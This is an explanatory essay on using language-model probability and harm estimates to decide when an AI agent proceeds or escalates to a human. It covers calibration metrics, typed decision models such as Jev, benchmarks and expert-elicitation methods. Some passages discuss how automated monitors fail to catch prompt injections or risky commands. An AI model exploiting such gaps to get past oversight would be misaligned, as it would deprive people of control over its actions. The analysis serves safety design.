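# Can language model estimates of probability and harm guide automated safety decisions?

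## What an automated safety decision needs from a number

A software agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, moving money, or changing records. Before an action that could do damage, the agent can go ahead, stop, or ask a person. Many designers have it choose by comparing a number with an action threshold, the level above which the agent must stop or ask. Increasingly, a language model supplies the number. In the access-control design of *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), a language model computes a risk score for the tools an agent requests and rates its own uncertainty. If either figure passes a set limit, the request goes to a human security officer. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content-moderation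 system in which a second model estimates the probability that a language model has classified an item correctly. If the estimate is low, the item goes to a human reviewer.

How good the number has to be depends on the decision it feeds, and a small example shows how demanding that can get.

### The rule and its inputs

An agent is about to run a database migration, a scripted change to the way a company stores its records. A failed migration would cost the company $50,000. An engineer can check the script first, which takes $25 worth of working time, and suppose for now that the engineer catches every fault. Write p for the probability that the unreviewed migration fails, H for the harm if it does, and c for the cost of review. Going ahead costs H with probability p and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs p × H, the expected harm. Review costs c every time. The agent should therefore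 proceed without review if

p × H < c, that is, if p < c / H = 25 / 50,000 = 0.0005.

That is one failure in 2,000 migrations.

Weather forecasters have used this rule, which they call the cost-loss model, for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives it for someone deciding whether to grit a road or protect a crop, who should act when the probability of bad weather exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss. The ratios Richardson collects from real users range from 0.01 (the low end for loading extra fuel onto aircraft) to 0.125 (winter road gritting). The migration's ratio is one twentieth of the smallest of these. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for language model agents. An agent should ask a human when its probability of being right falls below 1 − c/H, which is 0.9995 for the migration. They also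 prove that a constant bias in the estimates raises the average cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

The rule needs a probability, a magnitude and a threshold, and an error in any of them can reverse the decision. If a migration's real chance of failure is 0.0002, its expected harm is $10 and the agent should go ahead. If the model puts the chance at 0.001, the agent calculates an expected harm of $50 and pays for a review it did not need. If the model gets the probability right but nobody has noticed that the backups are out of date, and a failure would really cost $200,000, the true expected harm is $40 and the agent wrongly proceeds. If an engineer is free and the check costs only $5, the $25 threshold is too high and the agent should request a review even when the expected harm is $10.

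An agent will behave as if it had a threshold even if nobody chose one, so the threshold is easy to forget. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a prediction task, told them how accurate predictions of that kind were, and let each model act or escalate. They estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which was 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

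The migration rule also rests on assumptions that often fail. One is that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) gives a threshold for reviewers who make mistakes. If escalated work comes out right with probability q, the agent should escalate when its own chance of success is below q − c/H. With a reviewer who is right 999 times in 1,000, the agent should ask only when its chance of failure exceeds 0.0015, three times the original figure, because review now prevents fewer failures. The rule also assumes that every consequence can be given a monetary value and that only the long-run average matters. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows how much the second of these assumptions can matter by simulating months of daily warnings for a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, with protection costing a tenth of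 the loss. Average losses were lowest when the system raised false alarms on 8% of the quiet days, but a high percentile of the monthly loss, which measures how large losses get in bad months, was lowest at 23%. A company that a single $50,000 loss could bankrupt therefore has reason to review more often than the p × H < c rule implies.

### Three ways to read a number from a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The number it gives is called a stated probability. In the procedure from *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model answers a question, then receives a second message requesting only the probability that its guess is correct, and a script extracts the number from the reply. Stated probabilities tend to cluster on a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence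 Estimates for Classification* (2026) attributes part of this loss of detail to recording only the digits the model produced, which discards how likely other digits were. It proposes averaging over the possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An operator with access to these token probabilities can read them directly and ignore the model's reply. Suppose the operator asks the model whether it is true that the migration will fail, and the model gives 0.06 to "True" and 0.54 to "False", with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. The usual formula, P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), gives 0.06 / 0.60 = 0.10. The result depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers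 from five models on four question sets and measured the probability of the same answer tokens while changing only the text before them. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer.

A typed decision model, also sold as a "System One" model, takes a description of a situation and a question with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer rather than text. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, announced the first such product, Jev, in September 2026. According to TypeSafe AI's developer guide, *Introduction*, Jev can answer yes/no questions, choose from a list, or give a score on a scale whose levels the caller describes.

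Jev's probabilities are too coarse for the migration decision. Li, He and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Calibration* that they come in steps of 0.01, and cite an audit of 2.4 million answers, none of which was 0. The lowest value an operator can expect is therefore 0.01. Multiplying that by $50,000 gives $500, which is enough for the agent to send every migration to review, whatever the script contains.

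### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the events it gives a 20% probability happen. The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the analyst sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities, often ten bands of equal width, and finds the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of cases in which the event occurred. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each group, and a perfect score is zero.

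The Brier score is the average over all cases of (p − y)², where p is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Analysts measure ranking ability separately, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case where the event happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it did not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

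Here are ten unusually fragile migrations, two of which failed, with scores from two imaginary models.

| Migration | Score A | Score B | Failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | no |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | no |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | no |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | no |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | no |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | no |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | no |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | no |

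Model A gives both failures a higher probability than every success, so its AUROC is 1, but its calibration is very poor. Its estimates differ from the observed failure rates by 0.1 for the two cases at 0.9, 0.7 for the four at 0.7 and 0.6 for the four at 0.6, which gives an ECE of 0.02 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.54. Its Brier score is 0.342. Model B gives every migration the overall failure rate, so its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.16. Its AUROC is 0.5 because identical estimates can't separate failures from successes.

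If a failure in these ten cases costs $50 and a review costs $25, the threshold is 0.5. A's scores then send all ten cases to review, which costs $250. B's scores send none, and the two failures cost $100. Reviewing only the two bad migrations would cost $50, and raising model A's threshold to 0.8 would achieve this. People often don't adjust the threshold. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes users of typed decision models keeping the default of 0.50 without checking that it suits their task. The operator could also keep the threshold and recalibrate A, using recorded outcomes to fit a correction that turns raw scores into frequencies. Recalibration would not help B, because its scores contain nothing to correct.

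*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) uses a model like B to argue that researchers should stop judging probabilities by calibration alone. It recommends proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score. The expected value of a proper score is best when the reported probabilities match the distribution of outcomes, so the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Real models can also rank inputs well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, a small model for detecting unsafe text, on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in material an AI system will read. Its AUROC was 0.968, but its ECE was 0.474. If the scores had been calibrated, letting through every input that scored below 0.15 would have kept the expected share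 of attacks among those inputs under 15%. The actual share was 47.8%, in a test set where half the inputs were attacks. An untuned version of another model, Kev, had an ECE of only 0.051 but an AUROC of 0.599 when sorting relevant from irrelevant documents in a set drawn from StackOverflow.

None of these summary figures closely measures accuracy near the probabilities that matter for the migration decision. If a model gives 0.005 to events that happen at a rate of 0.0005, the error adds at most 0.0045 to its ECE, too little to notice in a table of results, but it raises the calculated expected harm from $25 to $250. The Brier score has a related weakness. Richardson shows that the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast's Brier score with that of the base rate, equals the forecast's total value to a population of users spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios from 0 to 1. For forecasts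 of heavy rain, which occurred 2% of the time, the Brier skill score was 0.06, although some users with low ratios got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

### Percentile estimates of the harm

The $50,000 in the example is an estimate, and a single figure doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Analysts who question human experts therefore often ask for three figures, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An engineer might answer $2,000, $12,000 and $225,000 for the cost of a failed migration. This means the engineer sees a 5% chance that the cost is below $2,000, an even chance that it is above or below $12,000, and a 5% chance that it is above $225,000.

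The rule needs the average cost, which is far above the median when the upper tail is long. The extended Pearson–Tukey approximation, a standard shortcut, estimates the average by weighting the three percentiles by 0.185, 0.63 and 0.185. For the engineer's answers it gives about $49,600, close to the figure in the example. An agent that used the median of $12,000 would set its threshold at about 0.0021 and skip review on migrations up to about four times as risky as the rule should allow.

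Percentiles can be checked in the same way as probabilities. If an expert gives 5th and 95th percentiles for many quantities, about 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 90% between the two, and 5% above the 95th. An expert whose ranges between those percentiles contain only half the true values is overconfident, even if each range looked sensible at the time.

### Why one case settles nothing

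Suppose a model gives the migration a failure probability of 0.0005, the agent goes ahead, and the migration fails. The estimate may still have been right, since events with that probability do happen. Ferrer and Ramos make the general point that, outside simulations, nobody knows the true probability for a single case, so nobody can compare the model's figure with it. An analyst can, however, compare a set of estimates with a set of outcomes.

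The set must be large when the probability is small. At a failure rate of 0.0005, a run of 2,000 migrations has a 37% chance of containing no failures. At twice that rate the chance is still 14%, so 2,000 successes in a row do little to distinguish an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one. Messoudi and Mansar show that the smallest failure-free sample that can certify a risk below α with error level δ is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up. For a risk of 5% and an error level of 10%, the formula gives 45 cases. For the migration's risk of 0.0005 at the same error level, it gives 4,605 cases, which must all be free of failures and of the same kind as the migrations to come.

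### Four positions and five questions

People who design or study automated safety systems disagree about how to use a model's number. Some would act on it directly, using a threshold computed from how bad each kind of error would be, because some models now provide probabilities trained for calibration. Others would first test the model as they would a human expert, with seed questions whose answers they already know. Statisticians who work on risk control would treat the number only as a score and use recorded outcomes to set the threshold. Still others would leave estimates out of the decision and specify in advance which actions require a human.

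They part on five questions:

1. Are the probabilities that models give accurate, and consistent with one another?
2. Can a model judge how large a harm would be, as well as how likely?
3. Do numbers seen beforehand, response scales and wording shift the estimate?
4. Does success on test questions carry over to rare harms?
5. How much error can a decision rule absorb before it does worse than a simpler policy?

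## The case for acting on the model's own probability

Any policy for running database migrations contains a judgement about risk. A company that lets its agent run every migration unreviewed assumes that the failure rate is below the threshold of one in 2,000, while a company that sends every migration to an engineer assumes that it is above. Whoever writes a list of forbidden commands also judges risk, for example by deciding that deleting a table is too dangerous and renaming a column is not. People who would act on a model's estimate want such judgements stated as probabilities. An engineer can log each probability beside the outcome, check later whether migrations given a 2% chance of failure failed about 2% of the time, and then correct the estimates or move the threshold. A fixed rule treats careful and careless scripts alike and provides no estimate to check against outcomes.

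*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) argues that well-calibrated confidence lets a system decide when to trust a model and when to fall back on something else. Almeida, the founder of TypeSafe AI, argues that a company can't automate a task if the model gets it right 95% of the time but gives no sign of which cases are in the other 5%. Almeida holds that ordinary language models are overconfident and inconsistent when asked for a confidence estimate, and proposes models whose only output is a set of probabilities. Programmers would use them as "smart if-statements", where the model judges whether a condition holds and ordinary code determines what happens next.

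### How a typed decision model answers

The caller first sends the state, a description of the situation as text or structured data. For the migration, it might contain the script, the table sizes and the date of the last backup. The caller then adds one or more questions, and each question's type determines the form of its answer. In Jev, an answer can be yes or no, one of up to 255 options, or a level on a scale of two to ten levels. The model returns a probability for every permitted answer.

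*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines the class by three features. First, the model can answer only from the options in the request, but the caller may supply new options each time, unlike with an ordinary classifier, whose labels are fixed. Second, the model handles several questions about the same state together, but answers each without seeing its other answers. Third, the calling program is meant to use the probabilities themselves, for instance by comparing them with a threshold, and not just take the most likely answer.

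Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records Jev's answers about a support ticket from a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had to pay two contractors by Friday. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that billing should handle the ticket, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-level frustration scale, it gave 0.66 to "Frustrated" and an average level of 2.34, which lies between "Frustrated" and "Angry" if "Calm" counts as 0. All four answers arrived in 0.45 seconds. A program could automatically send this ticket to billing and hold back any ticket whose most likely team scored below, say, 0.8.

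Jev also attaches a "confidence" value to choices and scores. For a choice among K options, TypeSafe's documentation gives the formula as (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), where p is the highest probability, so the value is not a separate assessment of the answer. The billing answer gets (4 × 0.97 − 1) / 3 = 0.96. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, found a correlation of 0.9997 between the confidence values and the probabilities of the chosen options, and treated the former as adding no information.

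### Jev, the open versions and OpenAI's endpoint

TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. It charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Almeida reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds for Jev, compared with 3 to 329 seconds for frontier language models. Almeida also says that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that it can't return an answer outside the list it was given. It can still pick the wrong answer from that list.

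TypeSafe attributes Jev's probabilities to a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the goal is for these probabilities to match observed frequencies. Almeida's post also explains "calibrated" as higher confidence meaning higher accuracy. This is a weaker property, which model A in the ten-migration example had despite an ECE of 0.54. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, its training data or the reward used in RLCD.

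Language models can in principle be trained for calibration. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a method that uses calibration rewards to train them to give confidence estimates with their answers. Some open typed models include the Brier score in their training objective. If a model answers some kind of question correctly 80% of the time, always reporting 0.8 gives an average Brier penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, while always reporting 1 gives a penalty of 0.20. Training to reduce the penalty therefore pushes the reported probability towards the real frequency, at least on questions like those in the training set.

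Tang and Zheng count at least fifteen open systems with an interface like Jev's. Most of those with a documented method are ordinary language models that apply the "True"/"False" formula to all the permitted answer tokens. JevLite uses a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, and SemIf-4B uses a Qwen model with no extra training. Two smaller systems work differently. Laya computes a score from a marker placed beside each option, and Open-Jev computes one from the model's internal representation of the option's name and definition.

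Large companies quickly released competing products. Husain and Saha list ones from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI, all on the market by 20 October. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's product as built with its GPT-6 Luna model and up to ten times faster than Luna's usual interface. Willison (2026), in *Release*, notes that the API supports the same three question types as Jev, also accepts images, and costs 10 cents per million input tokens. Willison asked it whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0. An agent that got 0.0 for a migration failure would calculate zero expected harm, however large the possible loss.

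At least one company, the monitoring firm Datadog, already uses the endpoint to check agents' actions. In *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), Datadog engineer AJ Stuyvenberg says the endpoint helps score the risk of commands an agent writes to repair a fault, before the agent runs them. Measured by the time within which 95% of requests finish, it was 40 times faster than the frontier models Datadog compared, with similar accuracy. Stuyvenberg says this speed makes it possible to build the check directly into the repair process.

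### How Jev did on 37 public datasets

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran the largest independent test, reported in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They tested Jev 1.13 on 37 public datasets in more than 200 language varieties. The tasks covered text classification, routing, inference, reading comprehension, commonsense reasoning, moderation, legal text and scoring against a rubric. They wrote one question template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples from outside the test data, then froze it. The prompts included no worked examples. The 346,009 requests took a little over five hours and cost $9.15, or about 38,000 decisions per dollar. At that rate, the $25 spent on the engineer's review would pay for nearly a million such decisions.

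For comparison, the researchers gave the same requests to two language models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. They turned off the models' written reasoning, assigned each permitted answer a one-token code, and applied the same formula to the codes, so all three systems returned the same kind of output.

Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. In 11 of the 27 the confidence intervals did not overlap, which was true of none of Qwen's nine leads. Jev scored higher than Gemma on all 37. It did best on questions about the gist of a short text, with 96.5% accuracy on the sentiment of film reviews, and worst where labels were noisy, languages had little written material, or the judgement needed expertise. When asked which clauses in German consumer contracts were void, Jev reached an F1 score of only 0.204. (F1 combines the share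 of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.)

Jev was about as well calibrated as Qwen and better calibrated than Gemma. Averaged over the 33 datasets with a choice or yes/no question, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, against 0.075 for Qwen and 0.184 for Gemma. When all the multiple-choice answers were pooled, Jev's ECE was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.063, though three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers. Jev's calibration errors on the pooled answers were mostly overconfidence, and they were largest on the datasets where it was least accurate.

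The accuracy of Jev's probabilities also depended on the form of the question. For single yes/no questions, its average probability of "yes" was 0.465 and the true rate was 0.518. For batches of yes/no questions about mostly rare labels, such as whether a comment expresses each of 28 emotions, the average was 0.209 and the true rate was 0.041. Jev answers each question separately, so its answer about one emotion doesn't account for the fact that only one or two usually apply. An operator who screens an agent's commands against a long list of rare hazards would be asking similar questions. If Jev's estimates were five times too high there as well, the calculated expected harm would also be five times too high, and many safe commands would go to review.

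The finding that best supports acting on a model's own probability is that its more confident answers were more often correct. The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence and withheld the least confident ones, as a system would if it passed them to a person. Accuracy on the rest rose steadily as they withheld more. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the four datasets on which the researchers compared the models this way.

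| Dataset | Jev, all answers | Jev, most confident half | Qwen, all answers | Qwen, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (77 kinds of bank query) | 79.7 | 96.3 | 77.4 | 94.5 |
| ANLI (inference, written to mislead models) | 73.9 | 86.9 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 91.8 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 97.6 |
| Belebele (reading in 122 language varieties) | 86.7 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 97.7 |

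If a bank let Jev route only the half of its queries on which Jev was most confident, it could expect about 3.7% of those to be misrouted, compared with 20% if Jev routed them all. The gain depends on the task. On ANLI, 13% of Jev's more confident answers were wrong, and on a dataset of emotions in tweets, 27% were.

Some of Jev's scores may overstate its ability. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, yet Jev got 94.3% on the MMLU subjects that need calculation and 91.3% on the others. Both open models scored lower on the calculation subjects. Reordering the answer options made no difference to Jev's score, and removing the questions lowered it almost to chance, so Jev had not simply memorised the position of the right answers or the sets of options. Deußer and colleagues still consider exposure to the questions in training the most plausible explanation, and they advise caution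 about Jev's results on other long-established English tests.

Jev also chose every action in five games, which is closer to an agent's work than answering a single question. It completed 35% of a set of simulated household tasks, against 54.5% for Qwen. In FrozenLake, a player crosses ice with holes in it and may slide sideways when moving. Jev almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole, and Qwen failed in the same way. Answering separate questions well evidently did not make Jev cautious over a sequence of moves.

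### What the new interface adds

Tang and Zheng read 28 papers on typed decision models, all posted between 19 and 24 September 2026, and asked how much of the reported benefit came from the interface itself. Answering this requires comparing a typed model with an ordinary language model whose label probabilities are read directly. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 did not make this comparison, and it was unclear whether one other did.

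The five that did so found no independent gain in accuracy. Ren and colleagues, who built JevLite, also fine-tuned the same Qwen model to write its answers and read the probabilities of the label tokens. That version had an AUROC of 0.950, against 0.974 for an ensemble of three typed models, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yu and Yao held the underlying model, data and training budget constant and got an average accuracy of 0.761 with either method. Tang and Zheng conclude that the underlying model and its training matter more than the method used to obtain the probabilities.

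Jev also scored lower than stronger language models on hard tests. It was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro on a contract-reading task and 14.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on JudgeBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers. When papers reported that Jev matched the best models, the test was often so easy that every strong model scored close to 100%.

The clearest gains were in speed and cost. Most studies that timed single requests to Jev found median response times between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several found that frontier models cost tens to hundreds of times as much. These gains depended on the comparison. In a study of network management, storing the answers to repeated requests reduced the typical time difference between Jev and its competitor to under a millisecond. The same research group found Jev about 70% cheaper than a DeepSeek model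 on one workload and 1.7 times as expensive per call on another.

Denney and DiGiuseppe compared Jev with low-cost models when they repeated seven political science studies. Jev took 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, and GPT-6 Luna took 0.75 to 1.04. At OpenAI's rate for immediate answers, Jev was cheaper than Luna on six of the seven tasks. Luna was cheaper on six at the batch rate, but batch answers can take up to a day, which is too long for an agent waiting to run a command. Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than Luna's token probabilities on all eight tasks where the researchers compared them, but not consistently better than Qwen's.

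These results weaken the case for Jev more than the case for acting on a model's probability estimate. If an ordinary model's label probabilities work about as well, an operator who can run an open model can get the same kind of estimate without TypeSafe. Many operators can't read those probabilities, though. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position for Luna, and none when the model reasons first, while Anthropic returns no token probabilities. For users of closed models, a typed endpoint provides an estimate they would otherwise have to ask the model to write out.

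### Whether the number is a probability

Critics object that a number between 0 and 1 need not be a probability. Any program can divide a set of positive scores by their total to get figures that add up to 1, but that arithmetic doesn't tie them to how often migrations fail. Training for calibration has limited benefit. Denney and DiGiuseppe note that any calibration RLCD achieves is on TypeSafe's training data, which may look quite different from a company's migrations. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that even a calibrated figure describes many cases on average, not the one at hand.

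Those who would act on the number largely accept this, but they reply that operators should test the model on their own task and pass a case to a person or a stronger model when confidence is low. AI Engineer describes developers trying Jev on their own data to set thresholds for human review, and TypeSafe AI includes "confidence-gated routing" among its recommended designs. Jack & Jill, a recruitment company, ran such a test before it changed models. It uses a cheap model to cut 6,000 candidates for a job to 2,000, and it compared Jev with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on past candidates for 150 jobs. Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the people whom hiring managers later asked to meet and Gemini's kept 93.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The switch cut the token cost per thousand candidates from about 76 cents to 9 cents.

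Tests like this can also rule a model out. Husain and Saha had six typed models look for errors in 100 labelled records of an apartment-leasing agent's work. They wanted at least 80% of the flagged records to contain an error and at least 80% of the records with errors to be flagged. Three models could meet both requirements with a suitable threshold, but Jev could not. They advise choosing the threshold by splitting the labelled cases into five parts, setting it on four, checking it on the fifth, and repeating until each part has served as the check.

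The choice of threshold can matter a lot. Deußer and colleagues found that Jev separated injections from other prompts well on a set of 116 prompts, with an AUROC of 0.982, but caught only half of the injections at the default threshold of 0.5. On a dataset of unfair terms of service, tuning the thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples raised Jev's F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75. Tuning changed nothing for the void German clauses, because Jev's scores did not separate them from valid ones well enough.

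Deferring when confidence is low is a weaker safeguard. It doesn't catch confident mistakes, and escalating to a second model helps little if that model makes the same errors. Low confidence is also different from high risk. Suppose an operator asks Jev whether the migration will fail or succeed, and it returns 0.01 and 0.99. TypeSafe's formula gives a confidence of 0.98, so a system that defers only uncertain answers would let the migration run, even though the expected harm is $500, twenty times the cost of a review. The operator has to ignore the confidence value and compare the probability of failure with the action threshold. Jev's steps of 0.01 are too coarse for that comparison here, but they can be fine enough when less is at stake. If a failure would cost only $500, the same $25 review gives a threshold of 0.05, and the operator could use Jev's output after checking how often migrations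 scored near 0.05 actually fail.

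## The case for examining the model as an expert

Nuclear engineers and climate scientists often need numbers for events that nobody has observed, such as a meltdown at a particular plant or the loss of an ice sheet, so they ask specialists. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had several hundred experts estimate hundreds of quantities over several years for its 1990 assessment of five US plants. Specialists can be badly wrong while sounding sure, so analysts developed set procedures, known as structured expert judgement, for questioning them and, in some cases, testing them first.

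Some researchers would treat a language model the same way. They want to know how well it did on similar questions with known answers, and if it did badly, they would give its estimates little or no weight in deciding whether the migration runs. It matters little to them whether a probability came from a typed decision model trained for calibration or from an ordinary model that wrote one down.

### Delphi and the Sheffield method

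Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

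The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) brings the experts together. Each expert first judges the quantity independently, using a shared dossier of evidence. They then discuss their differences with a facilitator and try to agree on one probability distribution for the group.

In the summer of 2025, ten language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered two questions in the SHELF format. One asked for the length of the largest living giant squid, the other for the fall in UK deaths if fine-particle pollution dropped to the World Health Organization's guideline. The models had to rely on a supplied dossier, and each answered both questions five times. All ten gave coherent first estimates with reasons. At the step for checking and revising their figures, about half sometimes changed a number in a way that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. Nobody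 knows the length of the largest living squid, so the trial could test whether models follow the format but not whether their estimates are accurate.

### The classical model

The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, adds a test. The analyst asks each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the answers to several seed questions as well as the target questions. These divide the possible values into four bins, lowest to highest, which should hold about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

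Call the expected shares p and the observed shares s. The classical model measures the gap between them with the relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ), summed over the four bins.

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, and the total is zero only when the observed shares match the expected ones. Even an ideal expert will rarely match them exactly in a short test, so the analyst needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. For an ideal expert answering N seed questions, 2N × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the area under this curve above the observed value, which is the probability that an ideal expert would deviate at least this much by chance.

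Suppose two engineers each answer ten seed questions about the cost of past software failures.

| | Below 5th | 5th–50th | 50th–95th | Above 95th | I(s, p) | 2N × I | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Overconfident engineer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For the careful engineer, the two outer bins contribute 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.139 and the two inner bins contribute 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.45) = −0.094. The unrounded values add up to 0.044. Multiplying by 20 gives 0.89, and 83% of the chi-square curve lies above that. No expert can score higher on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer bin. The overconfident engineer's ranges held only four of the ten true costs, and an ideal expert would get a result that bad about once in 550 tests.

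Small differences in this score mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes an expert who gives the same ranges as another expert with a score of 0.83, but whose medians exactly match the true answers to four questions. An answer equal to the median is counted in the bin below it, so the counts become 1, 6, 2 and 1, and the score drops to 0.39. The chi-square curve is also a rough approximation with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane would use the score mainly to separate experts above a limit such as 0.05 from those below it. In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored under 0.05, so a language model that failed the test would have the same result as most of the human experts who took it.

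An expert could pass by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model also computes an information score. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' percentiles, plus the true value if it is a seed question, and extends it by 10% at each end. Let rₖ be the fraction of this range that lies in bin k. The information score is

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

averaged over the questions. It is zero for someone who spreads probability evenly over the whole range and rises as the percentiles draw together. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2.

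The analyst multiplies each expert's statistical accuracy by their information score, sets the product to zero if statistical accuracy is below a cut-off, and scales the results to add up to 1. These are the weights for averaging the experts' distributions for each target question. Suppose the careful engineer has an information score of 0.55 and the overconfident one 1.2. Their products are 0.46 and 0.002, so the careful engineer gets 99.5% of the weight, or all of it with a cut-off of 0.05. The overconfident engineer's narrow ranges gave about twice the careful engineer's information score, but less than 1/400 of the statistical accuracy.

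Hanea and Nane compared such weighted averages with plain averages in 63 studies that had at least ten seed questions. In each study, they chose the cut-off that gave the combined distribution its best score. The weighted version had clearly better statistical accuracy in 51% of the studies and clearly worse in 8%. These figures overstate the advantage of weighting because the same questions were used to set the weights and to make the comparison, but Hanea and Nane cite tests on held-out questions in which weighting also did better.

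The seed questions need careful selection because the method assumes that performance on them predicts performance on the target questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, in the same format as the target questions and preferably from the same field. The best ones are about figures that are still unknown but will soon be published. Using unpublished figures matters even more for a language model, because its training data may include any figure published before its training ended.

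An operator could examine a model on migrations by asking it to estimate the repair costs of 15 or 20 past incidents that appear only in the company's private records. If the model's statistical accuracy were below 0.05, the operator would have good reason to ignore its range for the cost of the next failure. The model's estimate of the failure probability is harder to examine, because analysts use Cooke's classical model almost entirely for quantities on a continuous scale, such as costs or durations. Cooke also proposed a version for probabilities of discrete events, but it needs many more seed questions and analysts have rarely used it.

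### Seed-weighted panels of language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapted Cooke's idea to a panel of seven language models. Three were strong commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the other four varied in ability. All seven answered exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten choices per question, and wrote out a probability for every choice. Within each subject, 20% of the questions were used as seeds and the rest were used for testing.

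For each model and subject, Zheng and Zhang averaged, over the seed questions, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. The model's weight is proportional to exp(τ × this average), where a larger τ favours the better models more strongly. With τ = 1, their usual setting, the weight is proportional to the geometric mean of these probabilities. If two models have geometric means of 0.8 and 0.4, they get two thirds and one third of the weight.

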